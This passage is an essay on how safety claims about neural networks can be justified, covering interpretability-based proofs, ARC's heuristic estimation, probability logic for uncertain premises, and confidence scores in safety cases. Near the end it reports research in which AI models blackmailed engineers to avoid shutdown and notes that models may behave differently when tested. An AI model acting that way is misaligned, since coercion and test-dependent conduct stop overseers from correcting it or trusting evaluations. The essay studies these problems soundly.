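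### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by working out what its weights compute. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues investigated whether such explanations make it easier to prove things about a network. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. They used a different random seed for each network, so the weights differed. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

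The researchers first worked out how one of these networks does the task, then confirmed that the others work the same way. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how much each item in the input contributes to the output. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. A 30 therefore gets about 77% of the attention it shares with a 29, and more than 200,000 times as much attention as a 20. The network then copies whatever it has attended to. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 1 input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

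Each theorem that Gross and colleagues prove states that a network's accuracy is at least some figure b. The proof consists of a general argument that a certain calculation never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever the network's weights, and a record of running that calculation on a particular network. The record is much longer than the argument, so they estimate a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the calculation. They measure how tight the bound is by dividing b by the true accuracy, so a perfect bound scores 1.

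The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The other proofs use parts of the explanation to avoid most of this work.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
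| The same, without a correction for shared numbers | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The second proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. If no single smaller number can make the network give the wrong answer, no mixture of smaller numbers can either. To cover the input (12, 50, 7, 31), the proof checks inputs such as (12, 50, 12, 31) and (7, 50, 7, 31). The last number has to stay the same because the network produces its answer at that position. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers, and it counts the network's answer as wrong whenever it can't show that the answer is right.

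The shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Since attention depends mainly on size, a proof can group all the numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst about the group. This saves time but introduces the same kind of looseness as the interval arithmetic described earlier. Suppose one quantity is −10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, while another is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −10. A correction moves the part of the second quantity that depends only on y into the first before taking minimums, which gives the correct answer of 0. On the trained networks, this correction doubled the proved accuracy with almost no extra computation.

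Gross and colleagues tried 100 variants of these shorter proofs, for a total of 102 strategies including the two longer ones. Some variants guaranteed only an accuracy of less than a thousandth of a percent.

The last column of the table is their measure of how much the explanation leaves out. It counts the numbers that someone would still have to fill in by observation to describe the network's behaviour completely, if the explanation has the right structure. Brute force explains nothing, so it needs all 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. The shorter proofs generally left fewer numbers to fill in. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. An explanation that covers more of the network therefore seems to allow a shorter proof, and a more accurate one seems to allow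 a tighter bound. Elgin's felicitous falsehoods make the bound measurably looser here, because the proof has to allow for every difference between the simplified account and the actual network.

### Errors that cancel for no reason

Shortening a proof can loosen its error limit very quickly. The attention pattern in these networks comes from multiplying several tables of weights together. One component of the product, which tracks the size of the numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so ignoring the rest adds little error. An even shorter proof would simplify each table separately before multiplying. The errors are still small in practice, but the proof must cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that this gave an error limit orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless.

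For example, if 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, most of them cancel and the total is typically about 1. If they all have the same sign, the total is 100. A proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it can rule out that case, which may require checking the errors one by one.

Gross and colleagues call these structureless errors. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up from layer to layer. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that better interpretability will eventually make it possible to prove claims about large networks. Researchers might understand all the structure in a network and still be unable to prove much about it, because a proof would also have to account for the structureless errors.

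### Whether the explanation supplies the justification

The brute-force proof gives the best bound in the table, and someone could carry it out without knowing how the network finds the largest number. It justifies its conclusion as well as any calculation could, so understanding is not a general requirement for justified belief about a network. Understanding does shorten the work. With eight numbers instead of four, there would be about 281 trillion inputs, and even a small photograph has far too many possible versions to check.

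Later work clarifies the role of the explanation. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, like working out the overall effect of shuffling five cards twice. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in incompatible ways. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had overlooked, including a symmetry that lets a proof skip many cases. They then wrote programs that take a network and an explanation and return a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

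Their new explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time that brute force takes. The earlier explanations gave no useful bound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising way to judge interpretability research for this reason, since plausible explanations have often turned out to be incomplete or simply wrong. (Jaburi worked on both papers.)

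Wu and colleagues designed their programs so that a false explanation can produce a weak bound but never a false one. Someone could therefore feed in an explanation they don't believe and still be justified in accepting the result, much as a verifier's certificate is valid however the solver found it. The calculation justifies the conclusion, while the explanation helps people find the proof. This counts against the claim that only understanding can justify a premise, but not against the practical claim that nobody will find a short enough proof for a large network without understanding it.

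So far, people have mostly written these proofs by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general recipe. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe the activity in every layer of the first one as a combination of a few features from a long list. The recipe turns this description into a proof by bounding the description's error at each layer. But errors also pass from one layer to the next and can grow. If each layer can at most triple an error, four layers can multiply it by up to 81, before counting any new errors.

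The researchers applied the recipe to a language model that writes simple stories. The limits were informative for single layers of one type but too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model. Much of the looseness came from features that affect the same neuron at once. The researchers penalised this during training and got crosscoders in which one feature usually dominates at each neuron. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved 63% of what the full description achieved, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

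The proofs about the largest of four numbers also have an advantage that the braking engineers lack, because the task is defined exactly and all inputs are stipulated to be equally likely.

### Explanations that further argument can overturn

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, funded the work on the largest of four numbers, but its researchers think that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. Proving that something has no hidden structure is often extremely hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros in the long run, although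 there is no known reason why they shouldn't be.

ARC wants to replace proofs with heuristic explanations, which give a best guess based on the structure people have pointed out so far, on the default assumption that there is no more. For the digits of π, the best guess is that each digit appears one tenth of the time. In a vision network, suppose a neuron that detects curves feeds into a later curve detector. A proof about the later neuron would have to rule out the possibility that another neuron cancels the signal, whereas a heuristic explanation can rest on the assumption that there is no such neuron until someone finds one.

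The conclusion is therefore open to revision. ARC hopes to make it robust by searching thoroughly for structure, an approach similar to Rushby's practical version of indefeasibility. When ARC applied the idea to the networks that find the largest of four numbers, it estimated the errors instead of assuming the worst, and came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

A method that permits best guesses needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which adds two quantities measured in bits. The first is how much detail from the network the explanation includes without giving a reason for it, and the second is how surprising the behaviour still is given the explanation. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs.

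- With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads, so the total is 256 bits.
- The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit and leaves 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106 bits of surprise, for a total of about 107.
- One half of the circuit turns out to be the exact negation of the other. Either a statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains. Describing the match between the two halves costs 23 bits, which is the total.

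The third explanation amounts to a proof, but the second doesn't, because many circuits that end in an OR gate sometimes output FALSE. The second explanation alone gives a reason to expect TRUE more often than not, but not to expect it every time.

In the braking example, a heuristic estimate could replace the test results. The derivation would stay the same, and new information could still overturn the support for premise A. ARC is interested in such estimates because tests are unlikely to reveal failures that are very rare or that a system avoids whenever people are testing it. ARC wants to estimate how often an AI system will cause a catastrophe, and to train the system until the estimate is acceptably low.

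### Estimating a network's output without running it

In 2025 ARC settled on a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding what networks output. This goal is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation* states the principle as the claim that whatever people can estimate by random sampling, they should be able to estimate at least as well with an algorithm that exploits the underlying structure. ARC calls such methods mechanistic. The conjecture is bold, since it implies that someone with enough information about how two chess programs were created could estimate one's win rate against the other without having them play.

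Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved the goal for one class of networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, and its width is the number of neurons per layer. The weights are random, as they are before training begins, and the inputs follow a bell curve. The task is to find the average output of a particular network.

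If the input to a ReLU neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging the outputs from 10,000 random inputs would typically give an estimate within about 0.006 of that value. In a wide network, each neuron in the next layer adds up many small contributions, so its input is again close to a bell curve, and the algorithm can calculate the new mean and variance and repeat the process. Because the bell curve is only an approximation, the algorithm also tracks cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more of them generally improves the estimate but takes more computation.

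For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to get an error of about ε. Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of a fixed depth, their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so it is faster by a factor of n once the network is wide enough. The theorem holds only for small enough ε and covers neurons that compute polynomials, but the experiments used ReLUs. At a width of 256, the best algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms are often slower in actual running time because ARC has made little effort to optimise them.

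The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output exceeds a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples take. Sampling is nearly useless for probabilities well below 1 in 5,695, because the event will probably never occur in the sample. The mechanistic estimate had a relative error of less than 30% even for probabilities a hundred times lower, about 1 in 570,000. If something similar worked for an obstacle detector, the engineers could support a much stronger premise than 3,000 trials allow.

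However, the estimates are not guarantees. The theorem limits the average error over random choices of weights, so the error for a particular network could be larger. The researchers measured the errors in the experiments by comparing their estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples. Trust in the method in practice therefore rests partly on how well it did in these tests.

The main limitation is that the estimates are designed for networks with random weights, while the networks people use are trained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular departures from the bell curve important, and the algorithm doesn't identify which ones to track. The researchers used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates get worse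 as the weights stop being random.

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the algorithm after each small change in training, using some kind of "advice" about which departures now matter. ARC expects this step to be much harder. ARC also needs a formula for the inputs, which exists for bell curves and chess positions but not for street scenes.

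### Empirical regularities

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, came to doubt the plan for a related reason. The language model GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack". The full explanation involves an American election, but none of that is inside the network, which learned only that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in its training data. Matolcsi calls facts like this empirical regularities, and an explanation of a trained network has to take them as given.

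It is hard to decide which facts to accept without explanation. If "Obama follows Barack" needs none, someone could claim that "the system behaves well whenever we test it" needs none either, and then the explanation would add nothing to the tests. But demanding an explanation for every fact is no better. A network might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A program that searched for the best explanation could waste effort rediscovering the theory of gravity, which plays no part in how the network works.

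An obstacle detector contains many such regularities. Suppose researchers discovered that it recognises pedestrians by a certain outline of head, shoulders and legs. They would understand the network much better, and they could guess that it might miss someone carrying a large box. But they could learn how many pedestrians on the road have that outline only by observation. Understanding the weights would change, and perhaps reduce, what the engineers need to measure, but premise A would still rest partly on measurement.

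One defender of ARC's approach replied that training already solves a version of this problem. Nobody tells a network which facts to memorise and which to derive from something more general, yet it learns to do both. A search for explanations, run alongside training, might learn to make the same distinction. Matolcsi answered that the comparison doesn't help with deception, because all of an explanation's capacity may go to describing whatever makes the network perform well, leaving none to describe a hidden motive that doesn't affect performance.

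An ARC researcher, speaking personally, at first defended the more limited goal of developing a formal theory of heuristic explanations that people could convincingly apply to neural networks, whether or not the larger plan worked. After further discussion, the researcher agreed that no realistic use of the theory in alignment can avoid empirical regularities, since any system worth worrying about will have learned from real data. The researcher still expected the problem of handling these regularities to become more concrete once a theory existed for purely mathematical tasks, but accepted that ARC should work on both in parallel.

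## How doubt about the premises adds up in the conclusion

Neither tests nor an understanding of the weights will make premise A certain, and premises B and C are uncertain too. *The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995) begins with the question of what someone should think about a conclusion when they can see that the argument for it is valid and think, without being sure, that the premises are true.

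A valid proof guarantees its conclusion only when every premise is true. Probability logic studies how doubt about the premises affects the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* distinguishes it from inductive logic, which covers evidence that supports a conclusion without proving it, as the 3,000 trials support premise A. Probability logic applies once the engineers have a credence in each premise and a valid proof.

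### Adams's rule

The main result follows from a principle that Edgington treats as fundamental. If exactly one of several possibilities must happen, their probabilities add up to 1.

Each of A, B and C is either true or false, and so is the conclusion, Q. That makes sixteen possibilities. The braking proof rules out the one in which A, B and C are true and Q is false. Q is therefore true in every remaining possibility where all three premises are true, and it may be true in others as well. Adding up the probabilities gives

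P(Q) ≥ P(A and B and C).

The same reasoning works for doubts. If Q is false, at least one premise must be false, so the doubt about Q is at most the probability that some premise is false. That probability is at most the sum of the three separate doubts, because the sum counts a possibility twice if two premises are false in it, and three times if all three are. So

doubt(Q) ≤ doubt(A) + doubt(B) + doubt(C).

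This is Adams's rule, named after the philosopher Ernest Adams. Adams and Levine call it an elementary theorem of probability, and it holds for any number of premises. In the braking example the doubts are 5%, 2% and 3%, so the engineers should have at most 10% doubt about the conclusion, or at least 90% credence in it.

If the premises are independent, the engineers can instead multiply their probabilities. The probability that all three are true is then 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 90.3%. This is slightly higher than the 90% they get by adding the doubts, because the sum repeatedly counts cases where more than one premise is false.

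The premises may not be independent. For example, B and C could both be false if the roads are more slippery than the engineers expected. A shared cause like this makes the failures tend to occur together. If the doubt about each premise stays the same, this makes it less likely that any premise is false, so the probability that all three are true rises above 90.3%. It can't exceed 95%, the credence in the least certain premise. If the failures tended to exclude each other, the probability would fall below 90.3%, but never below 90%. Adams's rule holds however the failures are related. Multiplication is also exact without independence if the engineers choose their credence in B assuming A is true, and their credence in C assuming A and B are both true.

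Further trials could remove nearly all the doubt about A, but B and C would still contribute 5%, so raising the guarantee above 95% would require reducing the doubt about B or C. Alternatively, the engineers could make a weaker claim. With the same trials and uniform prior, they can have 99.75% credence that the miss rate is at most 1 in 500. The proof then gives them at least 94.75% credence that at most 1 encounter in 500 ends in a collision.

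### When a premise is false but the conclusion is true

The engineers should have at least 90% credence in the conclusion, and perhaps more, because it can be true even if a premise is false. Suppose premise A is false because the network misses 1 obstacle in 900. If a fifth of the missed obstacles are pedestrians who jump out of the way, and the car always stops in time for the obstacles the network detects, there is only 1 collision in 1,125 encounters, so the conclusion is still true.

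To get an estimate instead of a minimum, the engineers need to know how likely the conclusion is if some premise is false. If they put this at 60%, and treat the premises as independent, their credence in the conclusion should be

0.903 + 0.097 × 0.6 ≈ 0.96.

The 60% has to come from evidence outside the proof, such as accident records for similar cars. Without such evidence, the engineers can rely only on the minimum.

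### Long arguments

Three fairly secure premises support a fairly secure conclusion, but the guarantee weakens quickly as an argument gains premises. The table assumes a credence of 99% in each premise.

| Number of premises | Minimum credence by Adams's rule | Probability that all are true, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 90% | 90.4% |
| 50 | 50% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 0% | 36.6% |

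With 100 premises, each carrying 1% doubt, the doubts add up to 100% and the rule guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing 95% credence in the conclusion would require 99.95% credence in each premise.

When the guaranteed minimum probability of a conclusion is zero, its actual probability can also be zero. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% probability of losing. But the 100 claims that each ticket will lose together imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. Multiplying their probabilities would give 37%, which is wrong because the claims aren't independent.

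This is a version of the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961. It seems reasonable to believe that any particular ticket will lose, and to believe whatever follows from reasonable beliefs. But then it would be reasonable to believe that no ticket will win, even though everyone knows that one will.

David Makinson described the preface paradox in 1965. A careful historian believes every statement in her new book because she has checked each one, but in the preface she apologises for the errors that no doubt remain. Her belief in each statement seems reasonable, and so does her belief that some are wrong, yet these beliefs can't all be true. If the book makes 1,000 independent statements and she is 99.9% sure of each, the probability that they are all true is about 37%. The mathematicians who first classified the finite simple groups were in much the same position.

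### What the paradoxes do to closure

Both paradoxes threaten closure when there are several premises. Suppose a person is justified in believing a claim whenever their credence in it should be at least 95%. Closure then holds for a single premise, since anything that follows from a claim is at least as probable as the claim itself. But it fails for several premises, as the braking example shows. The engineers' credences in A, B and C are 95%, 98% and 97%, so each premise meets the threshold. If the premises are independent, though, the probability that all three are true is only 90.3%, which is below the threshold. Raising the threshold doesn't prevent this, because the same problem arises with more premises.

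Kyburg responded by giving up the principle that people may combine their justified beliefs. On his view, a person may believe of each lottery ticket that it will lose without believing that they all will. The drawback is that people can no longer accept a conclusion just because it follows from things they justifiably believe. They also have to keep track of how much doubt has built up. This seems right for safety arguments, since reviewers ought to be tracking that doubt anyway.

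Others deny that people are justified in believing that a ticket will lose. John Pollock argued that the reasons for the 100 beliefs defeat one another, since they are equally good and can't all lead to the truth. Dana Nelkin argued in 2000 that the odds alone don't justify such a belief, because the belief has no causal connection to the ticket's losing. Nelkin's argument may not apply to premise A, because the network's actual miss rate helps to explain why it detected 3,000 obstacles in a row, whereas a ticket's losing explains nothing about the odds. But neither argument helps much with the preface. The historian has ordinary historical evidence for each statement, and if that doesn't justify her beliefs, hardly anyone has justified beliefs about history.

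Richard Jeffrey and other philosophers who work with probabilities would ask only about credences, not about what people may believe outright. The paradox then disappears, because the historian's high credence in each statement is consistent with a low credence that they are all true.

The view that a valid proof passes on justification is compatible with these paradoxes. Its first condition requires the engineers in the braking example to have justification for "A and B and C" as a single claim, and the paradoxes show that they can't establish this by approving the premises one at a time. The paradoxes also do little to weaken short arguments. Adams and Levine point out that the lottery example needs many premises. If a valid argument has only a few premises and each is nearly certain, its conclusion must be nearly certain too.

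### Confidence scores for safety cases

Safety cases often have hundreds of premises. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives developers two ways to calculate confidence in the conclusion of a tree-shaped argument. Developers assign a credence to every piece of evidence and every assumption at the bottom of the tree, then either add the doubts or multiply the credences as they work up to the conclusion.

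Credence falls quickly from one level of claims to the next. Suppose every claim depends on three subclaims and a side-claim, and everything at the bottom has a credence of 99%. Multiplying the credences gives 96% for claims one level up, then 85%, 52% and 7% for the next three levels. If the developers add the doubts instead, claims at the fourth level get zero.

The product depends only on the premises at the bottom of the argument, so rearranging the steps above them doesn't change it, and deleting a branch raises it. If the braking engineers delete premise B, the product rises from 90.3% to 92.2%, even though they no longer have any reason to think the car stops in time.

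Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a developer can't just delete a branch. Unless the branch was redundant, the remaining premises no longer imply the conclusion, so the developer has to strengthen them, which will make them harder to support. Conversely, adding steps can raise the final confidence even though it adds premises, because people can check two small steps more reliably than one large one. The American standard for aircraft software, for example, requires an extra layer of detailed requirements for the more critical programs. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust a score to reflect the benefit of smaller steps. The adjustment makes sense, but it makes the score depend more on the assessor's judgement.

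They also ask how modern aircraft can be so safe when calculations like these give such low scores. Part of their answer is that a false premise often does no harm. A flight controller reads its sensors and corrects its output many times a second, so if a rare fault spoils one output, the next few will usually correct the error. Aircraft also carry duplicate systems that can outvote a faulty one. The scoring method ignores these protections because it gives the argument no credit for cases in which a premise is false.

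### Scores that hide missing evidence

Researchers had proposed many more elaborate ways to calculate confidence in safety cases. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of them for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. Six used theories that treat uncertainty separately from disbelief, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway took the inventors' own examples, changed them slightly, and looked for absurd results. They found some for nine of the twelve. Two of the others came without a worked example that they could reproduce, and they couldn't build a fair test from the example for the third. (Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 paper gives the count as all twelve, which is too high.)

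In one test, the technique gave an overall score of 0.80 to the evidence that the developers had dealt with a system's 21 hazards. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the evidence about one hazard with evidence that strongly suggested the developers had not dealt with it, and the overall score fell only to 0.77. Next they described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.08.

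In an example of another technique, the premise was that the developers had eliminated two hazards, and the conclusion was that the system was safe. When confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. A third technique relied on a questionnaire about the people who had compiled the list of hazards. One question was whether there was information about their competence, so engineers with a well-documented history of incompetence could earn a very high score.

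Adams's rule was not among the twelve, and it avoids the first two of these mistakes. If an argument needs a premise with a credence of 0.1%, the rule can't guarantee a credence above 0.1% in the conclusion.

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the twelve techniques failed because they were used both to judge whether an argument is sound and to measure how much confidence it deserves. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers judge soundness first and don't calculate a score for an argument that fails. A reviewer who distrusted the list of hazards would reject the case before any calculation could hide the problem.

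Judging soundness first deals with the most embarrassing examples. But Graydon and Holloway also wanted evidence that different assessors arrive at similar scores and that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. They found no strong evidence that any technique was accurate enough to decide whether a critical system should go into service. Judging soundness first doesn't supply that evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby don't really claim that it does, since they recommend using the scores to compare arguments and find weak spots, and give little weight to their absolute values.

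### Confidence in frontier AI safety cases

Companies that build the most advanced AI models have begun to consider safety cases for them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the two calculations to part of a case about cyberattacks. The claim was that if criminals used the AI system for a new type of attack, the developers would take it offline within seven days. It rested on three subclaims:

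- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The developers update the safety case within five days of detection.
- They take the system offline within one day of learning that the safety case no longer holds.

Each of the three subclaims had evidence and a side-claim, and another side-claim connected the subclaims, making seven components. Barrett and colleagues gave these components illustrative credences between 60% and 90%. Multiplying the credences gave about 17%. Adding the doubts gave more than 100%, so Adams's rule set no minimum above zero for the conclusion's probability. For the conclusion to reach 95% by either method, all seven components would need credences of about 99.3%.

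Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely hard to achieve, given how little anyone understands about these systems, and the seven components are only a small part of the full case. They also observe that more thorough cases will tend to score lower, because every additional claim adds some doubt. (They describe both calculations as assuming independence, but only the product does.) One option they discuss is to make a weaker claim with more confidence, such as a limit on the probability of serious harm. The braking engineers do the same if they settle for 1 collision in 500.

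Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented the method, no longer recommend either calculation for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they choose a formula according to how the subclaims support the claim above them.

If two subclaims are independent reasons for the same claim, the formula multiplies their doubts. For example, testing might give 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code might give 90%. The claim is in doubt only if both methods have failed, so the doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5% and the confidence is 99.5%. The formula then multiplies this by the confidence that the two methods are independent. If that is 90%, the result is about 89.5%, which is less than testing gave on its own. Adding evidence can therefore still lower the confidence, because the formula leaves out the possibility that the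 program has no unreachable code even though the methods are related.

One way to combine subclaims about separate hazards is to average the confidence in each, weighted by risk. In one example, developers are 90%, 95% and 80% confident that their system can cope with three groups of hazards, which account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk. The average, 90.5%, is a reasonable credence that the system will cope with whichever hazard comes up next. It is too high for the claim that the system can cope with all of them, which can't have a probability above 80% since the developers are only 80% confident about the weakest group.

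The cyberattack example uses multiplication again. Each subclaim concerns what happens if the previous step succeeds, so the product is exactly the probability that every step succeeds. Before counting the final side-claim, this is 48% × 81% × 56% ≈ 21.8%. The product is only a minimum for the probability of the seven-day claim, because the developers would still meet the deadline if, for example, monitoring took two days but the update took only three.

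The braking proof needs all three of its premises, so the formulas that give higher confidence don't apply to it. Multiplying the doubts would give 99.997% confidence in the conclusion, which would be right only if A, B and C were each enough to establish it alone.

### The chance that the argument is unsound

A 10% doubt about a limit of 1 in 1,000 is a manageable problem. Doubt matters much more when a proof claims an extremely low failure rate. Suppose a report calculates that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the argument in the report is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and S for the argument's being sound. Then

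P(X) = P(X | S) × P(S) + P(X | not S) × P(not S).

Suppose a report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion, but there is a 0.1% chance that its argument is unsound, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of an unsound argument contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the total risk. The possibility that the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change this, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

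The same doubt makes little difference to a modest claim. Suppose a proof limits collisions to 1 in 1,000 encounters, but the rate would be 1 in 100 if the argument were unsound. A 0.1% chance that it is unsound raises the estimated rate by only about 1%. Under the same assumptions, the braking engineers' doubt of up to 10% about a premise could raise their estimate to 1.9 in 1,000, nearly twice the limit in the theorem.

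A 0.1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Even then, many flawed papers would escape retraction. Ord and colleagues suggest assessing an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. Calculations can go wrong even when lives depend on them. Hospital staff, for example, get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. A proof checker catches only calculation errors, so a machine-checked proof of a one in a billion failure rate deserves more trust than a calculation by hand, but it does not justify being anywhere near 99.9999999% confident that its premises are true.

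When a report gives the probability of a disaster as one in a billion, doubt about its argument should make people more pessimistic, because almost any other value would be higher. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, in general, doubt can make people less certain without making them more pessimistic, since the true risk might also be lower than the reported one.

A reader can also give doubt about the premises too much weight. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. The paper suggests a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 that the physicists' safety assessment contains an error, and concludes that this chance mostly determines the upper limit on the risk. That is correct as an upper limit, but it would be a very poor estimate of the actual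 risk. A mistake in the assessment wouldn't make the accelerator dangerous, just as a false premise in the braking proof wouldn't make the car crash, so the probability of disaster given a mistake matters as much as the probability of a mistake.

A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the chance that every argument is unsound, though not to zero. If two arguments each put the risk at one in a billion and each has a 0.1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. If the risk is still one in a thousand when both are unsound, the total risk falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. This calculation requires the arguments to be independent. Two proofs about the car that both relied on the same 3,000 trials would share any flaw in those trials, however different the proofs looked.

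## Whether test results support a premise beyond the tested cases

By themselves, the 3,000 trials show only that the network detected those 3,000 obstacles. Premise A covers encounters that haven't happened yet, so the engineers need a reason to treat the trials as evidence about those encounters.

### Measured and useful claims

Bloomfield and Rushby call a claim about the test results a claim about "something measured". They call a claim about what the results mean, such as premise A, a claim about "something useful".

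Their best example of a mistaken step between the two comes from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aeroplanes, and had counted the bullet holes in planes that returned damaged. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engines only 1.11. It would have been a mistake to armour the fuselage for that reason, because the holes showed where a plane could be hit and still get home. Planes with heavy engine damage were missing from the count because they had crashed, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines.

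The braking engineers would make the same mistake if they took their trials from recordings that the car saved only when the network reported an obstacle. Those recordings would contain no misses, however many obstacles the network had missed.

Evidence can also support a claim as a whole without supporting every part of it. Learning that a card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/4. The ace of hearts is red, but the probability that the card is red is still 1/2. Similarly, 3,000 detections in daylight make it more probable that the network works both by day and by night, but they may be no evidence that it works at night. Anyone with 95% credence in the whole claim must have at least 95% credence that the network works at night, and that credence needs a basis other than the daylight trials. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require evidence for every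 part of such a claim.

### Representative tests

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) argue that to measure reliability, testers must select each case with exactly the probability that it occurs in real use, and must have a sound way to tell whether the system handled it correctly. Any doubt about either should reduce confidence in the result.

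A test outcome is easy to judge when a person can see the obstacle in the photograph. It is harder to judge when a safety monitor can overrule a self-driving car, the example used in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026). If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, it may have prevented an accident or braked for no reason. Analysts have to simulate what the car would otherwise have done, and their answer depends on the simulation. Records can also omit important details, such as whether the monitor failed by braking needlessly or by not braking. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors who try to use such records cautiously can still be dangerously optimistic.

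A further problem is that developers can train networks on cases like the ones in the test. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had earlier put AI models into fictional ethical dilemmas, where some of them blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits. Training a model instead to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

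A good score is much better evidence when the test differs from the training data. A model that has learned to give advice and then behaves well in a dilemma of its own has at least carried something over from one situation to another, while a model trained on near-copies of the test may have learned only how to handle near-copies. So people can't tell what a score means without knowing what the model was trained on.

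A standard remedy for premise A is to set aside a random sample of encounters before training and use it only for the final test. This works if the engineers don't keep adjusting the network until it passes. For a claim like "this model behaves well", nobody has a list of situations to sample from, and the model might also behave differently when people are testing it.

### Changes after the test

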